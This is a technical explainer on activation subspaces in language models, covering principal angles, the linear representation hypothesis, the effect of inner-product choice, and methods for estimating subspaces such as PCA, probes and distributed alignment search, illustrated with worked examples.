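# Subspaces in language models: principal angles, orthogonality and separable knowledge

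## How language models hold information in vectors and subspaces

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each piece of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and researchers usually look in these vectors for what the model has stored about a subject. They often describe what they find as a subspace, a flat region of lower dimension inside the space of all the vectors the model could compute. If two subjects each have a subspace, the principal angles between the subspaces measure how much they overlap. If a model's subspace for virology were at right angles to its subspace for cookery, an engineer might hope to delete the virology and keep the recipes, or to put the two subjects in different systems. Whether this is possible depends first on what the vectors contain.

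### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that many interpretability researchers study, has 32. A layer contains attention heads, which draw on the vectors of the current token and of earlier ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so the state of a token after layer ℓ is a running sum:

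h_ℓ = h_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_ℓ

Here h_0 is the starting vector and Δ_k is the total added by the components of layer k. This sum is the residual stream. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a communication channel shared by all the components. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds that it is the only one, so the output of a head in layer 5 can reach an MLP in layer 20 only through the sum. The formula leaves out the rescaling that components apply to the vector before reading it. After the last layer, another matrix converts the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

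An activation is the vector a model computes for a given token at a given layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. The same word can have many activations. For example, "Monday" has one at layer 2 and another at layer 28, and both can differ from one sentence to another.

### Directions, subspaces and projection

An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow of length 1. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. These lengths and angles are based on the standard inner product, and a different inner product can give different angles.

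A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions among them. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two independent directions give a plane. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the point in the subspace nearest to that vector. If u₁, …, u_k are mutually orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of h is (h·u₁)u₁ + … + (h·u_k)u_k.

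Take a toy activation h = (3, 1, 2) and the plane spanned by u₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and u₂ = (0, 0, 1). The dot products are 4/√2 and 2, so the projection of h onto the plane is (2, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (2, 2, 2). Subtracting this projection from h, which researchers call projecting out the plane, leaves (1, −1, 0). Suppose a later component reads one quantity along v = (1, −1, 0)/√2, which is orthogonal to the plane, and another along w = (1, 0, 0), which makes a 45° angle with it. The subtraction leaves the reading along v at √2 but lowers the reading along w from 3 to 1. In general, an edit inside one subspace cannot change what a linear readout takes from an orthogonal subspace, which is much of the reason researchers are interested in orthogonality.

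Two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one is orthogonal to every direction in the other. A floor and a wall are not orthogonal in this sense, even though they meet at a right angle, because they share a line.

Small subspaces seem to matter inside transformers. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of how layers pass information to each other, found that components of two language models write features into low-dimensional subspaces, and later layers read the features from them. One such subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has only three dimensions.

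### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single gender vector led from each female word to its male counterpart. The pattern was inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe word vectors got 75% of analogy questions right on one test and under 30% on a larger one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its modern wording, that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. The survey defines a feature broadly, as any property of the input that one can read from activations or change by editing them. It found five papers that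 used the term "linear representation hypothesis" up to 2022, and 447 in 2025.

The linear representation hypothesis covers several claims. One is that changing a feature's value shifts the activation by a constant vector, or displacement, as in the gender example. Another is that the feature can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, w·h + b. A third is that the feature lies in a subspace, which may have more than one dimension. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, therefore call the hypothesis a family of claims. They show that a displacement and a set of readout weights are different kinds of object, even though a program stores both as lists of d numbers. If every activation is doubled, the displacement doubles, but the weights must halve to give the same reading. As an example of confusing the two,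 they cite a study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who computed the difference between two average activations. In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues added this vector at its full length. In another, they removed the activations' component along the vector, which does not depend on the vector's length. They reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a network the hypothesis describes. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative. Researchers have now found several counterexamples to the strong form, including a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric shells. Lee and colleagues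 object that the weak form can't be refuted, because its defenders can always reply that any feature found not to be linear wasn't one of the "some". They propose that each claim be about one feature, at one place in one model, on one dataset.

Whether a linear readout works well can depend on the choice of feature alone. Nanda and colleagues fitted linear readouts to a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The readouts were 62–75% accurate at classifying stones as black or white, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". A subspace "for chemistry" is likewise specific to the dataset used to sample chemistry, and to one layer of one model.

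A model with 4,096 entries per activation has room for at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, and it presumably tracks many more features than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores features in directions that are only nearly orthogonal, which causes some interference between them. If two directions are 85° apart, a feature of strength 10 along one adds about 0.87 to the reading along the other. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), such errors are tolerable when features are rare, because few are active at once. The number of features that fit depends on how much interference the model can tolerate. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks but thought it unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Even when a feature is stored, a simple readout may not recover it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026)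 recommends testing overlap and recovery separately, since overlapping directions can carry values that a linear decoder fails to reconstruct.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. The researcher collects activations for texts with known labels, fits the probe's weights, and measures its accuracy on texts not used in training. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, unless the probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this by comparing a probe's accuracy on the task with its accuracy on a control task. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent. White and colleagues (2021) recovered sentence structure better with a non-linear probe than with linear ones, so the linear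 probes had missed some of the information.

An intervention changes an activation while the model is running and records what happens to the output. A researcher can add a vector (steering), project out a subspace, or swap the contents of a subspace between two prompts. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give the formula for a swap:

h_new = h_o + R Rᵀ(h_c − h_o)

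where h_o is the activation to be edited, h_c the activation from the other prompt, and the columns of R are orthogonal directions that generate the subspace. Inside the subspace the new activation agrees with h_c; everywhere else it agrees with h_o. They searched for an R that holds the starting month, then took its contents from "six months after October" and put them into "two months after April". If the subspace really holds the starting month for the model's purposes, the answer should become December. With eight dimensions, just before the MLP of layer 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, such swaps gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time.

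### Features that need two dimensions

Some two-dimensional features are just pairs of one-dimensional features that can vary independently, such as latitude and longitude. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, exclude these cases by defining a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for irreducible features using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie in calendar order around circles. A circle takes two dimensions because different points on it can have the same value along one axis, just as two o'clock and ten o'clock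 are at the same height on a clock face.

Researchers tested whether models use the circle by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In the activation of the day's name, they changed the position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced everything else with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. The result is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, which is about directions, but not against the subspace version.

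Some points in such a plane may not represent anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation for a day's name around the circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's behaviour changed little near each of the seven days and rapidly between them. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very late on Monday" shift the activation towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues also found this shift, but "very rainy", which doesn't refer to time, produced one of similar size.

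Clock time is represented mostly outside the weekday plane, with its main axis at an angle of 88° to the plane. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues pushed the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, and the predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours. Pushes of the same size along an early–late direction outside the plane moved it by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 the other. The intervention therefore agrees with the near-right angle in this case, but it doesn't show whether changing the hour would also leave the weekday intact.

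### Three senses of "the model knows"

When someone says that a model knows X, they may mean that X can be decoded from its activations, that the model uses X in computing its output, or that it answers questions about X correctly. The calendar experiments show how easily one of these can be true while another is false.

GPT-2 represents days and months in circles, so their order can be decoded with a probe. But on the arithmetic questions of Engels and colleagues, it got only 8 of 49 right for days and 10 of 144 for months, about what guessing would give.

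Llama-3.1-8B does much better at this, but it does not add by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues found the circular pattern at the token for the day or month. The model does the addition at the last token of the prompt, around layer 18, where their probes could not reliably find the circle. When asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 as it would for plain numbers, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers moved the relevant contents from "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered February. This is compatible with the earlier interventions on the circle, since the model can use the circle to identify the month in the prompt and do the addition elsewhere.

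A model can also hold information it can use and still give the wrong answer. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, Feucht and colleagues moved the subspace's contents from the month prompt into an addition prompt, and the model printed the correct sum (20 + 10 = 30 in this example) 63% of the time. In these cases, the model had computed the number in a form its own arithmetic could use but had failed to convert it into a month.

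A model may also answer correctly without containing a representation of the relevant knowledge that could be decoded. Smith borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a chess program might move its knights legally because of many small dispositions, none of which represents the rule about knights. If some of a language model's knowledge is tacit in this way, it has no subspace whose angle to another could be measured. The argument is only that this is possible, and it is unknown how much of a model's knowledge is tacit.

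Finding a subspace with a probe is evidence that information can be decoded from it. Separability concerns how the model uses knowledge to produce answers. Knowledge is separable if one can remove, change or transfer it while the model's other knowledge keeps working. If two subspaces are nearly orthogonal, is the knowledge in them separable?

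## Choosing the layer and the inner product

The angle between two subspaces depends on where in the model a researcher reads the vectors and which inner product they use. Changing either can shift the angle by tens of degrees without changing the model's outputs. A near-right angle is therefore not evidence for or against separable knowledge until both are chosen.

### A right angle that becomes 45 degrees

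Suppose a toy model stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), and reads them with the weights w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). The activation h = (3, 2) then gives the readings 3 and 2. If we transform every activation with the linear map A that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), h becomes (5, 2), and the angle between the two feature directions falls from 90° to 45°.

The readings stay the same if each weight vector w is replaced by A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A, because w·h = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah). The new weights are (1, −1) and (0, 1), which give readings of 5 − 2 = 3 and 2, as before. Nobody could tell from the readings alone which version of the model produced them.

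Each weight vector still has a dot product of zero with the other feature's direction: (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0 and (0, 1)·(1, 0) = 0. Adding more of one feature therefore doesn't change the reading of the other, even though the features are 45° apart rather than 90°.

Projecting out a direction is less robust. In the first version, projecting out the second feature's direction turns (3, 2) into (3, 0), with readings of 3 and 0. In the second version, projecting out (1, 1) turns (5, 2) into (1.5, −1.5), with readings of 3 and −1.5. Projection deletes the second feature in the first version but reverses its sign in the second, because the inner product determines which point of a subspace is nearest. Under the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ = u₁v₁ − u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ + 2u₂v₂, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are orthogonal again, and projecting out (1, 1) gives a reading of 0 for the second feature.

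Any two subspaces that share only the origin are orthogonal under some inner product. One can combine a basis of each, extend them to a basis of the whole space, and define an inner product that makes all the basis vectors orthogonal. Orthogonality is therefore meaningful only if there is an independent reason for choosing the inner product.

Real transformers allow less freedom than the toy example. A Llama model divides the residual stream vector by a multiple of its Euclidean length before each component reads it. The map A would change that length, but rotations preserve both length and angles. This gives some reason to use the standard inner product in the residual stream, but it doesn't guarantee that the angles reflect meaning.

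### Quantities that survive a change of coordinates

Yao and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Researchers making a claim about a representation should state which changes of coordinates they count as only redescribing it, and then rely only on quantities that those changes preserve. Yao and colleagues sort the usual quantities by the largest class of coordinate changes that leaves each one unchanged.

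| Allowed change | Form | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map | h → Ah + t, for any invertible A | dimension of a subspace; whether one subspace contains another; dimension of their intersection |
| Similarity | A is a rotation or reflection times one scale factor | all of the above, plus cosines, orthogonality, principal angles and the ranking of directions by variance |
| Isometry | a similarity with scale factor 1 | all of the above, plus lengths, distances and the size of a steering vector |

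Principal angles belong in the middle row because they are built from cosines. The cosine of the angle between u and v is ⟨u, v⟩ / √(⟨u, u⟩⟨v, v⟩). Multiplying the inner product by 7 doesn't change the cosine, because the factor cancels, but stretching one direction and not the others can change it. Without an inner product, we can only compare two subspaces by the number of dimensions they share, and two ten-dimensional subspaces estimated from noisy activations with 4,096 entries will almost certainly share none.

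An analysis can also depend on an inner product before it computes any angles. Subtracting one average activation from another doesn't require an inner product, but principal component analysis does because it ranks directions by variance, as does fitting a probe with a penalty on large weights. An analysis with several steps is generally unaffected only by changes that leave its most restrictive step unaffected. Yao and colleagues give the example of SVCCA, a method for comparing networks. Its second step, canonical correlation analysis, is unaffected by any invertible linear map, but such a map can change the result of its first step, which discards directions of low variance.

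Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that particular set of weights and the procedure that produced them. They argue that anyone who wants to generalise therefore has to show that the same geometry recurs across random seeds and training runs. Facts about one model may be enough for an engineer who only wants to edit that model.

### Queries, keys and the residual stream

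The freedom in the toy example does exist inside attention heads. A head multiplies one token's activation by a matrix W_Q to get a query q, and another's by W_K to get a key k. The dot product q·k then determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. If one replaces W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K, for any invertible Λ, every dot product stays the same:

(Λq)·(Λ⁻ᵀk) = q·k

If Λ is the map A from above, two queries at right angles end up at 45°, but the model still computes the same function. The cosine between two queries, or between two keys, can therefore change without changing what the model computes. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. This restricts Λ, but Λ can still scale each pair by a different factor, which is enough to change the cosines.

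KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. Yao and colleagues point out that it could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. They dispute only that the cosines explain why KeyDiff performs well. They suggest measuring the distance between two keys by the average of (q·(k₁ − k₂))² over the queries the head computes. This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and Λ doesn't affect it. The inner product here comes from the part of the model that uses the vectors.

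Subspaces of the residual stream don't have this problem. The rows of W_Q span the subspace from which a head reads its queries. Multiplying by Λ only mixes these rows, so they span the same subspace as before. The columns of the head's output matrix similarly span the subspace to which it writes. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared such subspaces across heads. If θ₁, …, θ_m are the principal angles between two m-dimensional subspaces, the projection kernel is

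PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ_m

It ranges from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to m for identical ones, and dividing it by m gives the overlap score. In the small version of GPT-2, activations have 768 entries and each head's subspaces have 64 dimensions.

The older Composition Score multiplies the weight matrices of two heads and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. It gives more weight to directions in which the matrices are large. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the Composition Score and the projection kernel ranked all pairs of heads similarly, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19, so the choice of measure matters most for the pairs a researcher would look at first. The projection kernel more clearly picked out connections found in earlier research on how GPT-2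 predicts which of two people a sentence should name next.

A high projection kernel shows that one head can read much of what another writes, but not that it does so on a given text. The kernel's value also depends on the inner product in the residual stream, with one exception. If the kernel between a writing subspace and a reading subspace is exactly 0, it stays 0 under every invertible linear map, provided the readout weights change to compensate, as in the toy example. Two orthogonal writing subspaces may not stay orthogonal under such a map, as when A changed the angle between two of them from 90° to 45°.

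### The causal inner product

At the end of the network, one can try to derive an inner product from the meanings of words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the last step of the computation. Let λ(x) be the final vector for a text x, and let γ(y) be the unembedding vector of a token y, which is the vector the model uses to score y as the next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

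P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and every λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x) adds the same term to every token's score, λ(x)·γ(y). This term cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every choice of A and does not determine the angles between unembedding vectors.

To fix them, Park and colleagues add a requirement about meaning, that the directions of causally separable concepts be orthogonal. They call an inner product that meets this requirement a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because a word can't be changed from English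 to both French and Russian at once. The direction of a concept W, written γ_W, is the common direction of differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king").

Finding such an inner product by checking thousands of concepts is impractical, so they derive it from the vocabulary. Write the inner product as ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, and suppose there are as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions. Put their directions, scaled to length 1 under M, in the columns of a matrix G. Since the columns are orthogonal under M,

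GᵀMG = I, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

Next, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of a separable one. Learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The value of concept W for a word with vector γ is γ_WᵀMγ, so the covariances between these values form a diagonal matrix V:

GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = V, and so Cov(γ) = GVGᵀ

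The entries of V are the variances of the concepts across the vocabulary. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them and set them all to 1. Then Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, which gives

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Measuring angles with this inner product is the same as whitening the vectors, which means multiplying them by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), and then measuring ordinary angles. Whitening rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Suppose the variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are only 11° apart, but whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. Whitening can also make orthogonal lines non-orthogonal. The lines through (10, 1) and (1, −10) meet at 90° before whitening and at about 46° afterwards.

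The derivation defines separable concepts as orthogonal, so finding a right angle between two concepts known to be separable tells us nothing new. Experiments can test whether the covariance formula behaves as the definition requires. For 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, most of them grammatical, most pairs were nearly orthogonal, and related concepts such as pairs of languages formed visible clusters. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that whitening makes even random concepts nearly orthogonal.

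Park and colleagues ran a more demanding test by changing the model's output. The theory predicts that adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W to the final vector will change concept W and no concept separable from it. They computed this vector for the male-to-female concept and added it to the final vector for prompts such as "Long live the". The odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while the odds of "King" against "king" did not change. When they added the largest amount, "queen" was the top prediction and "king" was no longer in the top five.

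### Why ordinary angles sometimes work

Park and colleagues were surprised to find that Euclidean angles in LLaMA-2 were mostly informative, since training doesn't determine the Euclidean inner product. Most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under it too, but the exceptions were worse than under the whitened inner product. The direction from frequent to infrequent words, for example, overlapped with many concepts it should have been separate from. In Gemma-2B, a smaller Google model, only the whitened angles reflected meaning.

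Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for the LLaMA-2 result in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They prove, in a simplified version of the training problem, that although many different weights would minimise the loss equally well, gradient descent tends to find weights that align a concept's direction in the final vectors with its direction in the unembedding vectors. When the two directions match, concepts unrelated in the training distribution become orthogonal in the ordinary sense. They caution that the conditions can fail in real language models, where the directions match only partially.

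In their simulations, models with enough dimensions represented different concepts in nearly orthogonal directions whether or not the concepts depended on one another. The theorem shows that independence leads to orthogonality, but the simulations make it difficult to infer independence from the angle between two directions.

### Before the last layer

The causal inner product is justified only at the last layer, where a dot product with γ(y) gives the token's score. Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues warn against using the theory to justify claims about them. But these layers are often the interesting ones. According to Lee and colleagues, probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle of the network and worse towards the end, and probes for time and place stop improving about halfway through.

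Even at the last layer, the formula is easy to apply to the wrong vectors. The inverse covariance applies to unembedding vectors. When these are transformed by A, final activations are transformed by A⁻ᵀ, so the matching inner product for activations is uᵀ Cov(γ) v, with no inverse. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the causal inner product, makes the same distinction between the two transformations.

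The difference is large in practice. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) studied 17 models and found that concept directions taken from activations lean towards the directions in which unembedding vectors vary least. In 13 of the models, they did so more than random directions. Differences between unembedding vectors lean towards the high-variance directions in the four models where this was checked. The formula Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W roughly predicts this contrast, because multiplying by the inverse covariance boosts the low-variance directions. Whitening activations as if they were unembedding vectors boosts those directions a second time, along with any noise in them.

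Acharya and colleagues also tested whether whitening helps carry concept directions from one language to another. Whitening with the real covariance beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with a fake covariance, which assigned the same variances to random directions, beat it in 51.0%. The particular directions of the covariance therefore added no measurable benefit, at least in this task.

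The choice of layer also limits which subspaces one can compare. Residual-stream activations have the same number of entries at every layer, so one can compute an angle between a subspace from layer 10 and one from layer 20. Yao and colleagues object that equal length doesn't make the coordinates equivalent. The running sum gives some reason to expect that a direction keeps its meaning from one layer to the next, but researchers need to test this. The token matters too, as the calendar experiments showed. The safest comparison of two subjects uses the same layer and the same kind of token for both. A sensible choice is a layer where changing the activation is known to change the model's answers about at least one of the subjects.

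### Which angles to report

Euclidean angles are the natural choice for predicting the effects of an edit in the residual stream, because projecting out a subspace usually relies on the same inner product. They describe how the edit will affect the two subspaces in that particular model, but they don't establish that the subspaces are unrelated in meaning.

Centred angles are Euclidean angles measured after subtracting an average activation. Activations often share a large common component, which can dominate the angles between them. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) are about 1° apart, but they point in opposite directions once their mean is subtracted. Centring is therefore important for subspaces fitted to raw activations, which might otherwise overlap only because both contain the common component. Subspaces built from differences between activations don't need centring, since the mean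 has already cancelled. Subtracting one shared mean from the virology and cookery activations keeps the difference between their averages, while subtracting a separate mean for each subject removes it. That difference may be much of what distinguishes the two subjects, so it helps to state which mean was used.

Whitened angles measure overlap relative to ordinary variation, so a few high-variance directions don't dominate the result. At the last layer, whitening with the unembedding covariance links the angles to the model's output, under the assumptions of Park and colleagues. At an intermediate layer, the covariance of that layer's activations is a more natural choice, but it is a statistical convention without comparable theoretical support. Whitening also magnifies directions in which there is too little data for reliable estimates.

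It is best to report at least the Euclidean and whitened angles, along with the layer, the token and the covariance used, and to centre the activations first if the subspaces are computed from raw activations. If two subspaces are near 90° under both inner products, the finding doesn't depend on which of the two is used. If they are at 90° under one and 46° under the other, as in the example above, their orthogonality depends on the inner product, and anyone using it to argue for separability needs a reason to prefer the one that gives 90°.

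## Estimating two subspaces and computing the angles between them

The directions in a language model are not labelled by subject, so a researcher comparing chemistry with the months of the year has to choose a layer and an inner product, then estimate a subspace for each subject from a sample of activations. The angles between the estimated subspaces can be computed exactly, apart from rounding, but the estimates themselves are inexact. Different methods can give different subspaces for the same subject, and noise tends to push the estimated subspaces towards a right angle even when the subjects share the same directions.

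### Principal components of class means

Suppose the subject is the months of the year. The researcher runs many prompts that mention a month, records the activation of the month's token at one layer, and averages the activations for each month. Centring these twelve class means on their overall average gives the rows of a matrix X, which a singular value decomposition (SVD) factors as

X = U S Vᵀ

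The columns of U are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are the columns of V. S is diagonal, with the singular values ordered from largest to smallest. The columns of V are the principal components, the directions along which the class means vary, and the first k of them form a basis of the estimated subspace. Twelve centred means span at most eleven dimensions because they sum to zero.

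This method finds the directions along which the classes differ most on average. It misses variation within a class, which may be noise or knowledge that the labels don't capture. It can also miss a low-variance direction that later layers depend on. The subspace will include accidental differences between classes as well as real ones, such as prompt length if the prompts about July happen to be longer than those about January.

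Pairing the prompts removes some of these accidents. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied how chat models refuse five categories of request, such as copyright violations and deception. They put each request into two prompts, one with an instruction to comply and one with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and subtracted one prompt's final-token activation from the other's. They centred these differences and kept the first two principal components. Centring removes the average difference, which is the kind of vector that Arditi and colleagues used as their refusal direction. The resulting plane describes how the difference varies from request to request, and it contains the average difference only if the requests also vary along that direction.

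All five categories end in the same choice between refusing and complying, which could make them look alike. So Sharma and colleagues pooled the contrasts, found the two components that correlated best with the model's preference for refusing, and projected them out of every category. This lowered the overlap score between categories, averaged over the last twelve layers, from 0.83 to 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, but raised it slightly in Gemma-2-9B (from 0.25 to 0.27) and Mistral-7B (from 0.30 to 0.33). Removing a shared signal may not make two estimated subspaces less alike, because other components take its place among the first two.

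### The span of probe weights

A linear probe for c classes has one weight vector per class, and together these span a subspace of at most c dimensions. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) used these subspaces to follow nine linguistic tasks through the training of BERT. They trained a probe for each task, found an orthonormal basis for the span of its weights, and computed principal angles between tasks and between stages of training. They also penalised complex probes so that each would use no more of the activation than its task required.

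If a probe uses a softmax, adding the same vector to every class's weight vector doesn't change the probabilities. The same is true of unembedding vectors. So it makes sense to subtract the average weight vector before estimating the subspace, which leaves at most c − 1 dimensions for c classes.

A probe's weights describe how to read a feature from an activation, and they can point in a different direction from the difference between the class means. Suppose an activation is (f + n, n), where f is the feature and n is noise that affects both entries. The class means differ along (1, 0). The best readout subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), at 45° to the difference in means. Because two methods can give different directions for the same feature, two subspaces are easier to compare if the same method produced both.

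A probe can also miss one of two directions that store the same information, because it may put all its weight on the other. The subspaces spanned by two subjects' probes can then be orthogonal even though the direction missed for one subject lies inside the other subject's subspace.

A probe that has learned nothing still has weights, so a researcher can still compute angles between its subspace and others. On a question-answering task, the probes of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues mostly stayed near the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. A researcher should check a probe's accuracy before interpreting its span, and compare the probe with one trained on the untrained network, as they did. Their probes also take a learned mixture of all the layers as input, so the subspaces for two tasks may come from different mixtures.

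### Distributed alignment search

Neither principal components nor probes test whether the model uses the subspace. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this part of the fitting. Feucht and colleagues used it to find the calendar subspaces whose contents they swapped between prompts. It works as follows:

1. State which variables the model is supposed to compute with, such as the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer.
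2. Collect pairs of prompts. For each pair, work out the correct answer if one variable took its value from the other prompt.
3. Choose a dimension k and start from a matrix R with k orthonormal columns.
4. Swap the contents of R's subspace between the two prompts, run the rest of the model, and measure how far the output is from the expected answer, using cross-entropy.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce this error. The columns stay orthonormal and the model's own weights stay fixed.
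6. On new pairs, count how often the swap gives the expected answer. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The columns of R are the first k axes of a rotated coordinate system, so DAS amounts to learning a rotation. For each task, Feucht and colleagues fitted R on 3,584 pairs and tested it on 512, using only questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly.

DAS finds a subspace that is sufficient for the swap, but it requires a precise hypothesis about how the swap should change the answer. We know what the answer should be if October replaces April, but not if virology replaces cookery. For factual knowledge, a researcher would have to choose narrower variables, such as the country in questions about capital cities.

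The resulting subspace may also include directions whose contents can be swapped without affecting the output. Including them doesn't increase the error, so the objective doesn't remove them. A ten-dimensional subspace may have only three dimensions that matter, but all ten affect the principal angles. Feucht and colleagues started each search among the principal components that explain at least 90% of the variance. This made the optimisation more stable, but it may also cause the irrelevant directions in two subspaces to overlap.

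All three methods start from labels or variables that the researcher supplies, unlike unsupervised methods such as neighbour distance minimization.

### Choosing the dimension

A common rule is to keep enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variation. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (Fang, Tzou and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to find directions that a small Qwen model hardly uses when reasoning about mathematics problems, so that further training could be confined to them. The threshold was 99% of the total squared length of the activations. A threshold this high can produce a subspace that fills most of the space. At the input to the attention heads, which has 2,048 dimensions, the subspace had 670 dimensions in the first layer and 1,655 in layer 30.

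Researchers can also choose a subspace's dimension by its effect on the model. Sharma and colleagues projected subspaces of one, two and three dimensions out of Gemma-2-9B and measured the change in its preference for refusing. The average effect on the category whose subspace they removed was 2.1 with one dimension, 4.3 with two and 4.2 with three. The effect on the other categories was 1.2, 3.8 and 5.1. They chose two dimensions because the third increased only the effect on the other categories, although one dimension was the most selective.

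With DAS, one can increase k until the accuracy stops rising. Feucht and colleagues tried up to eight dimensions, and up to sixteen for tasks where eight didn't reach 90%. The largest k usually did best, so a still larger one might have done better. For the first number in an addition, even the best subspace, with sixteen dimensions, gave the expected answer only 61.7% of the time.

These rules can give dimensions that differ by a factor of several hundred, and the choice affects the angles. Adding directions to a subspace can lower its smallest angle to another subspace but can never raise it, because the original pairs of vectors are all still available. So it is best to compute the angles for several dimensions and see whether the conclusion changes.

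It also helps to cut the list of principal components where there is a clear drop in variance. Let λ_k be the variance along the last component kept and λ_{k+1} the variance along the first one dropped. Let ‖E‖ be the size of the error in the estimated covariance matrix. The Davis–Kahan theorem, whose connection with principal angles *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) discusses, implies that

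sin θ_max ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λ_k − λ_{k+1})

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the estimated subspace and the true one. Suppose the first three variances are 10, 5 and 4.9 and the error is 0.2. Keeping one component gives a bound of 0.08, so the estimate is at most about 5° off. Keeping two gives a bound of 4, which is useless because a sine is never more than 1. The second and third components could change places from one sample to the next.

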